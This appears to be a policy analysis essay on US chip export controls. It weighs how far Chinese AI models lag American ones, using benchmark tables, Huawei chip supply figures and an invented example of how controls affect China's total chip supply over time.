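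This claim relies on rankings by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which placed K3 behind only two American models, both less than six weeks old. The blogger scaling01 replied in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that 58 percent of that index comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well. K3 looked weaker on Epoch AI's broader index, and it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on Epoch's test of hard mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports poor hacking results, which also suggest that K3 is weaker than the Artificial Analysis ranking implies.

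| Measured by | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
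| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, on Fedasiuk's report | Kimi K3 | A couple of weeks |

Apart from the last two rows, these estimates agree fairly well. Half a year is a reasonable figure for how far a strong new Chinese model lags across many kinds of task. The claim that Chinese models have "caught up" is true only for some kinds, such as building websites. The blogger calculated a lag of about five months from a preliminary score, but it fits the official tests.

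The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. K3 scored between two OpenAI models released in early February and early March 2026, so it was about five months behind when it came out. K3 has not improved since, and by early December American companies had had models at that level for nine or ten months. Zhipu's newer GLM-5.4 may be better, since the company says it matches models with two to three trillion parameters.

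The gap also looks wider when measured by how long China will need to match the best American model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The blogger projects that Chinese models will reach its level around March 2027, 11 months later. This forecast uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview, but it is closer to what a government wants to know.

Chinese models were about as close to American ones in 2026 as in 2023, or slightly closer, although American companies had far more chips. Critics conclude that the controls failed. Supporters answer that Chinese laboratories would otherwise have caught up, which is possible but can't be tested. Either way, Chinese laboratories had help that may not last. They used stockpiled and specially designed Nvidia chips, rented newer ones abroad, and trained their models on answers from American ones.

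### The test in 2027

The American rule on overseas data centres and the laboratories' own defences against distillation now threaten that help. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, according to The Business Times. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and it expects the interval between releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. A person with knowledge of its operations thought that the next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027 and that computing power available in China could not make up for the loss.

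Longer intervals between releases would widen the capability gap even if Chinese engineers remained just as skilled. If each new Moonshot model were five months behind on release day, the company would be 11 months behind just before its next release on a six-month schedule and 17 months behind on a 12-month schedule. Other Chinese laboratories would release models in between, so the national gap would grow by less.

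Moonshot's forecast is for the worst case and comes from anonymous sources. As alternatives, the company has tried to rent more computing power in Europe, plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, and has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's become harder to use. Zhipu has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of the defences against distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027.

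Kyle Chan of Brookings says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing distillation and losing rented computing power affect different stages of training. Distillation mostly helps with the later stage, which refines a model for particular tasks, so losing it slows smaller updates soon. Losing rented computing power hurts the long first stage, when a company builds a new flagship model. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

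Early attempts to train Chinese models without Nvidia chips have had mixed results. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they could not complete the run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Zhipu did better with GLM-5 in February 2026. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (Brookings, 2026) describes that model as relying entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI scores GLM-5 at 146.6, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released two weeks before GLM-5, scored 148.2, which put it about six months behind U.S. models. Doing without Nvidia may have set Zhipu back several months, but the margins of error overlap, and the two companies differ in more than their chips.

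### Serving the public

A company can build an excellent model and still be unable to run it for everyone who wants it. After Zhipu released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it cut daily new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of the previous level, according to an Asia Society essay. The essay also cites DeepSeek's frequent service problems, but companies with plenty of chips have outages too, so Zhipu's decision to turn away paying customers is better evidence of a chip shortage. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but that his company cannot meet even Chinese demand and has no plans to expand abroad for now, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

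Huawei is somewhat more competitive at running models than at training them. A chatbot first reads the whole question, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer piece by piece. Writing depends on fast memory because the chip rereads the model's parameters for each piece. Huawei made the 950PR for the first stage and saved its scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which handles the second. It also plans to link up to 8,192 chips in one system, so that each chip holds less of a large model. Measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

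A higher price has reduced this advantage. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, matching Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. But the memory shortage has already pushed the price above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to a Reuters report cited by Inc. Russia. At that price, a buyer gets little more than half as much memory speed per dollar.

China can spread its open-weight models abroad despite its chip shortage, because foreign companies run them on their own chips, but those companies collect most of the revenue.

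The controls may have encouraged this openness. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how often developers copied open language-model projects around major American policy announcements. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project associated with China and by 0.012 per American project. After 2022, Chinese researchers also turned relatively more often to subjects such as model compression. Comparing the two countries removes the effect of worldwide enthusiasm for AI, but not of events that mattered more in China, such as DeepSeek's success, so Jin and colleagues claim only an association.

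### Did the controls cause China's push?

China wanted to make its own chips long before the US export controls of 2022. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the hawkish Washington-based Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), cites the Big Fund of 2014, the "Made in China 2025" industrial programme and two five-year plans. The Asia Society essay makes the same point. Both conclude that the controls did not create the ambition and only made it slower and more expensive to achieve.

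CSIS analysts agree that the state drive began in 2014, but say the controls gave it the willing customers it had lacked. That claim is consistent with this history. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026.

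These figures are weaker evidence than they look. CSIS concedes that the gains in equipment probably come mostly from factories making older kinds of chips. Chinese companies' share of AI chip sales is also rising because Beijing, not Washington, has kept out Nvidia's H200.

A more serious difficulty is that Chinese AI chipmakers no longer lack customers. Huawei cannot fill its orders, and SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times. If a company already sells everything it can make, sending it more customers won't raise its output this year. This also weakens Jensen Huang's argument for selling to China, since Huawei would have lost almost no orders to Nvidia's H200s.

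The controls could still raise Chinese output later. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and it can spend such profits on new factories. Chinese laboratories that must use Ascend chips will also find and help fix faults in Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way, according to Epoch AI. This is probably the strongest argument for the CSIS view, but the benefits will take years to appear.

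In another article, CSIS argues that Huawei's recovery after Washington cut it off in 2019 shows that controls are "at best a short-term palliative". But Global Times dates the return of Huawei's phones with Kirin chips to August 2023, about three years after the restrictions took them off the market. Three years is a long time in AI, and an Ascend AI chip is much harder to make than a phone chip.

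The controls include two kinds of restriction that affect Chinese chipmakers in opposite ways, though both sides tend to treat them as one policy. Restricting Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while restricting memory and machinery limits what Huawei can make for them. CSIS notes that the second kind is easier to enforce, because chipmaking machines are heavy and few while chips are small enough to smuggle. Triolo has proposed lifting the memory controls altogether, according to the Asia Society essay, which opposes him. Since memory is Huawei's bottleneck, lifting them would probably help Huawei more than any other single change Washington could make.

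### An invented example

Whether the controls help or hurt China in the long run depends on how much faster its own chip output grows because of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China makes 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Without controls, it would also import 1 million equally good chips a year, and its own output would grow 60% a year. With controls, it would import none, but its own output would double every year because Chinese companies would have nowhere else to buy.

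| Year | Supply without controls (millions) | Supply with controls (millions) | Total since 2025 without controls | Total since 2025 with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 2026 | 1.32 | 0.40 | 2.52 | 0.60 |
| 2027 | 1.51 | 0.80 | 4.03 | 1.40 |
| 2028 | 1.82 | 1.60 | 5.85 | 3.00 |
| 2029 | 2.31 | 3.20 | 8.16 | 6.20 |
| 2030 | 3.10 | 6.40 | 11.26 | 12.60 |

With controls, China gets more chips a year from 2029 on than it would without them, and by 2030 it has more in total, so the controls end up helping it. If they raise growth only to 1.8-fold, its total doesn't pull ahead until 2032. If they add no growth, China gets a million fewer chips a year than it would without controls and never catches up.

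The result also depends on imports staying at 1 million chips a year with no improvement in quality, an assumption that favours critics of controls. The computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown roughly 1.6-fold a year. If the million chips that China gives up each year improve at that rate, doubled Chinese output overtakes in 2034 instead of 2029, and the total in 2035 instead of 2030.

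Real data could narrow some of these estimates. For the lost imports, the best sources would be Nvidia's Chinese orders before each new rule and the Commerce Department's licence records. Chinese companies probably inflated their requests to Washington, and an accurate count would exclude the chips that Beijing refused and those that companies rented abroad. For the starting output, Epoch AI's conversion into H100 equivalents is a better measure than a count of chips. The 240,000 Ascends with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026 equal about 120,000 H100s, and Epoch AI forecasts 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, so this part of the output would nearly triple each year.

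That growth rate is faster than anything in the example, but it doesn't show that the controls are helping China. Chinese memory production might have grown just as fast without them, because it started from almost nothing and the state was paying for it. To measure how much growth the controls added, a researcher would need to compare CXMT's and SMIC's expansion plans from before and after each rule. The months in 2025 when Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again might also help, if Huawei's orders rose during the ban and fell afterward. Limits on machinery could even slow growth, so that China makes fewer chips than it otherwise would every year the controls last.

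### If superintelligence comes soon

Someone who accepts every number in the table can still support the controls. In 2028 China has about half as many chips in total with controls as without them, but by 2030 it has more with controls than without. If AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2028, and whoever has it first can keep the lead, the later gain is worthless to Beijing.

A January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, summarised by Brookings, centres on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If it accelerates, they expect that rivals could not copy the technology quickly, and they want Washington to tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them. They also assume that China is racing at full speed. Beijing's refusal of the H200 chip makes that hard to believe, but their case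 for controls can hold without that assumption.

The Brookings article, published in February, uses the same question to defend Trump's looser policy. It argues that AI progress seemed to have stalled, so strict controls would only shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. That premise is now out of date. OpenAI's best models gained 24 points on Epoch AI's index in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then 8 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a slightly faster rate. Continued progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, but policymakers can no longer safely assume that progress is levelling off.

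A temporary delay could have permanent effects even without superintelligence. The Asia Society essay proposes keeping the controls until American chips, software and AI services are so widely used abroad that Chinese rivals cannot easily replace them. Open-weight models make this harder, since a customer can switch to one without buying a Chinese chip. Critics worry that the controls could also have a lasting benefit for Huawei, because its software will keep improving after they end if Chinese laboratories have to work with it for years.
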